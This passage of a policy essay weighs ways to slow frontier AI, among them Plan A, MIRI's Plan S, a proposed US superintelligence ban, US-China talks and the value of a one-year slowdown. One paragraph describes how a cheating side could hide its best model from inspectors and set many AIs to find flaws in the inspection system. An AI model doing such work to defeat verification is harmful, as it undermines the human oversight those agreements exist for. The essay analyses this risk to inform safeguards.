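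Even willing politicians would need to know which measures to order. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it may not bring. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway. If they have no good method ready, they may close a lab or two, ban new models or simply declare that AI may not improve itself. Leicht thinks limits on computing power are easy to game, and would combine them with safety tests and a direct limit on the speed of progress.

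Leicht opposes a full pause, calling it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects that pauses don't maximise the time people have at the most critical levels of capability. It argues instead for limits on research computing power that governments can adjust as AI advances, plus a tax on using models above a certain level. These objections are strongest against a short, early pause and weaker against one that lasts until researchers have solved alignment.

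### Plans that could last for decades

Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others published in July 2026, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, as Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and under an international agreement. A decade matches the lower end of Arnold's estimate of 10 to 30 years for the deep conceptual work on alignment. If that work takes 30 years, a decade would be enough only if AI made the research about three times as fast.

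Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's computing power if the other cheated, but it would need to detect the cheating quickly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if detection took several days, an intelligence explosion might be over before inspectors noticed it. A side caught halfway through could copy its best model and research to a safe place before losing its data centres, then start the next race with a decisive lead. It might also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the inspection system. Forethought therefore suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards that make them refuse such work.

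MIRI's Plan S, a draft agreement published in November 2025, would stop dangerous progress until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would also track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI.

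The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. This makes Plan S more suitable than Plan A for a problem that takes thirty years to solve, but enforcing it would require surveillance of researchers, which Carlsmith finds frightening. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

A country could also pass its own ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

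A broad list of precursors might cover systems that people already use. An American ban could in principle last for decades, but it wouldn't bind China, which might catch up in about a year. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about a slowdown, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage would help during a slower race, but it would help much less if a ban stopped American companies from using their chips for research while Chinese companies continued.

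### Where the talks with China stand

The two governments are talking, but about much less than Plan A or Plan S. Besides setting up the hotline for AI incidents, they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

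Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty in his September essay. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Requiring tests before models are released would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Even his hardest agreement would only slow AI down, while Plan S would stop the most dangerous AI development for as long as necessary.

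### Can one year lead to ten?

If alignment needs decades, the proposals that one government could adopt soon would provide very little of that time. A 60- to 90-day wait would add two to five months, at most a twenty-fourth of Arnold's lower figure of ten years. A 15% cap would add a year, which is a tenth of the lower figure and a thirtieth of the upper figure, thirty years. If AI assistants made alignment research ten times as fast, a well-timed year could provide ten years' worth of work, but nobody has shown that they can speed it up that much.

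Larsen and Dean say a one-year slowdown probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something like Plan A or Plan S. This could be worthwhile in Case B, where alignment is decades away but TAI is near. An extra year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by only half a percentage point in that case, while each percentage point added to the chance of a long joint pause lowers it by 0.7 points. A one-year slowdown that made a long pause ten points more likely would therefore cut the risk by seven points.

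According to Westover, one reason to expect some such effect is that a company that accepts a real loss now shows it is serious, whereas a promise to stop when things become dangerous is hard to believe. Starting early also leaves time to negotiate, while a last-minute stop would surprise other countries. A short slowdown could have the opposite effect if politicians decided they had dealt with the problem, or if China caught up and American voters concluded that caution had been a mistake. Larsen, Lifland and Westover recognise that a weak rule might crowd out a stronger one, but think the benefit of having a real standard probably outweighs that risk.

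Short slowdowns also differ in how much they help prepare for a long one. A company can postpone a training run for six weeks without anyone learning how to inspect a data centre. A 15% cap would require companies to count their chips, agree on what counts as capabilities research and let auditors see their records. A long agreement between rival countries would need all of these too, so a year under the cap could shorten the negotiations for Plan A or Plan S, even if alignment researchers made little progress.
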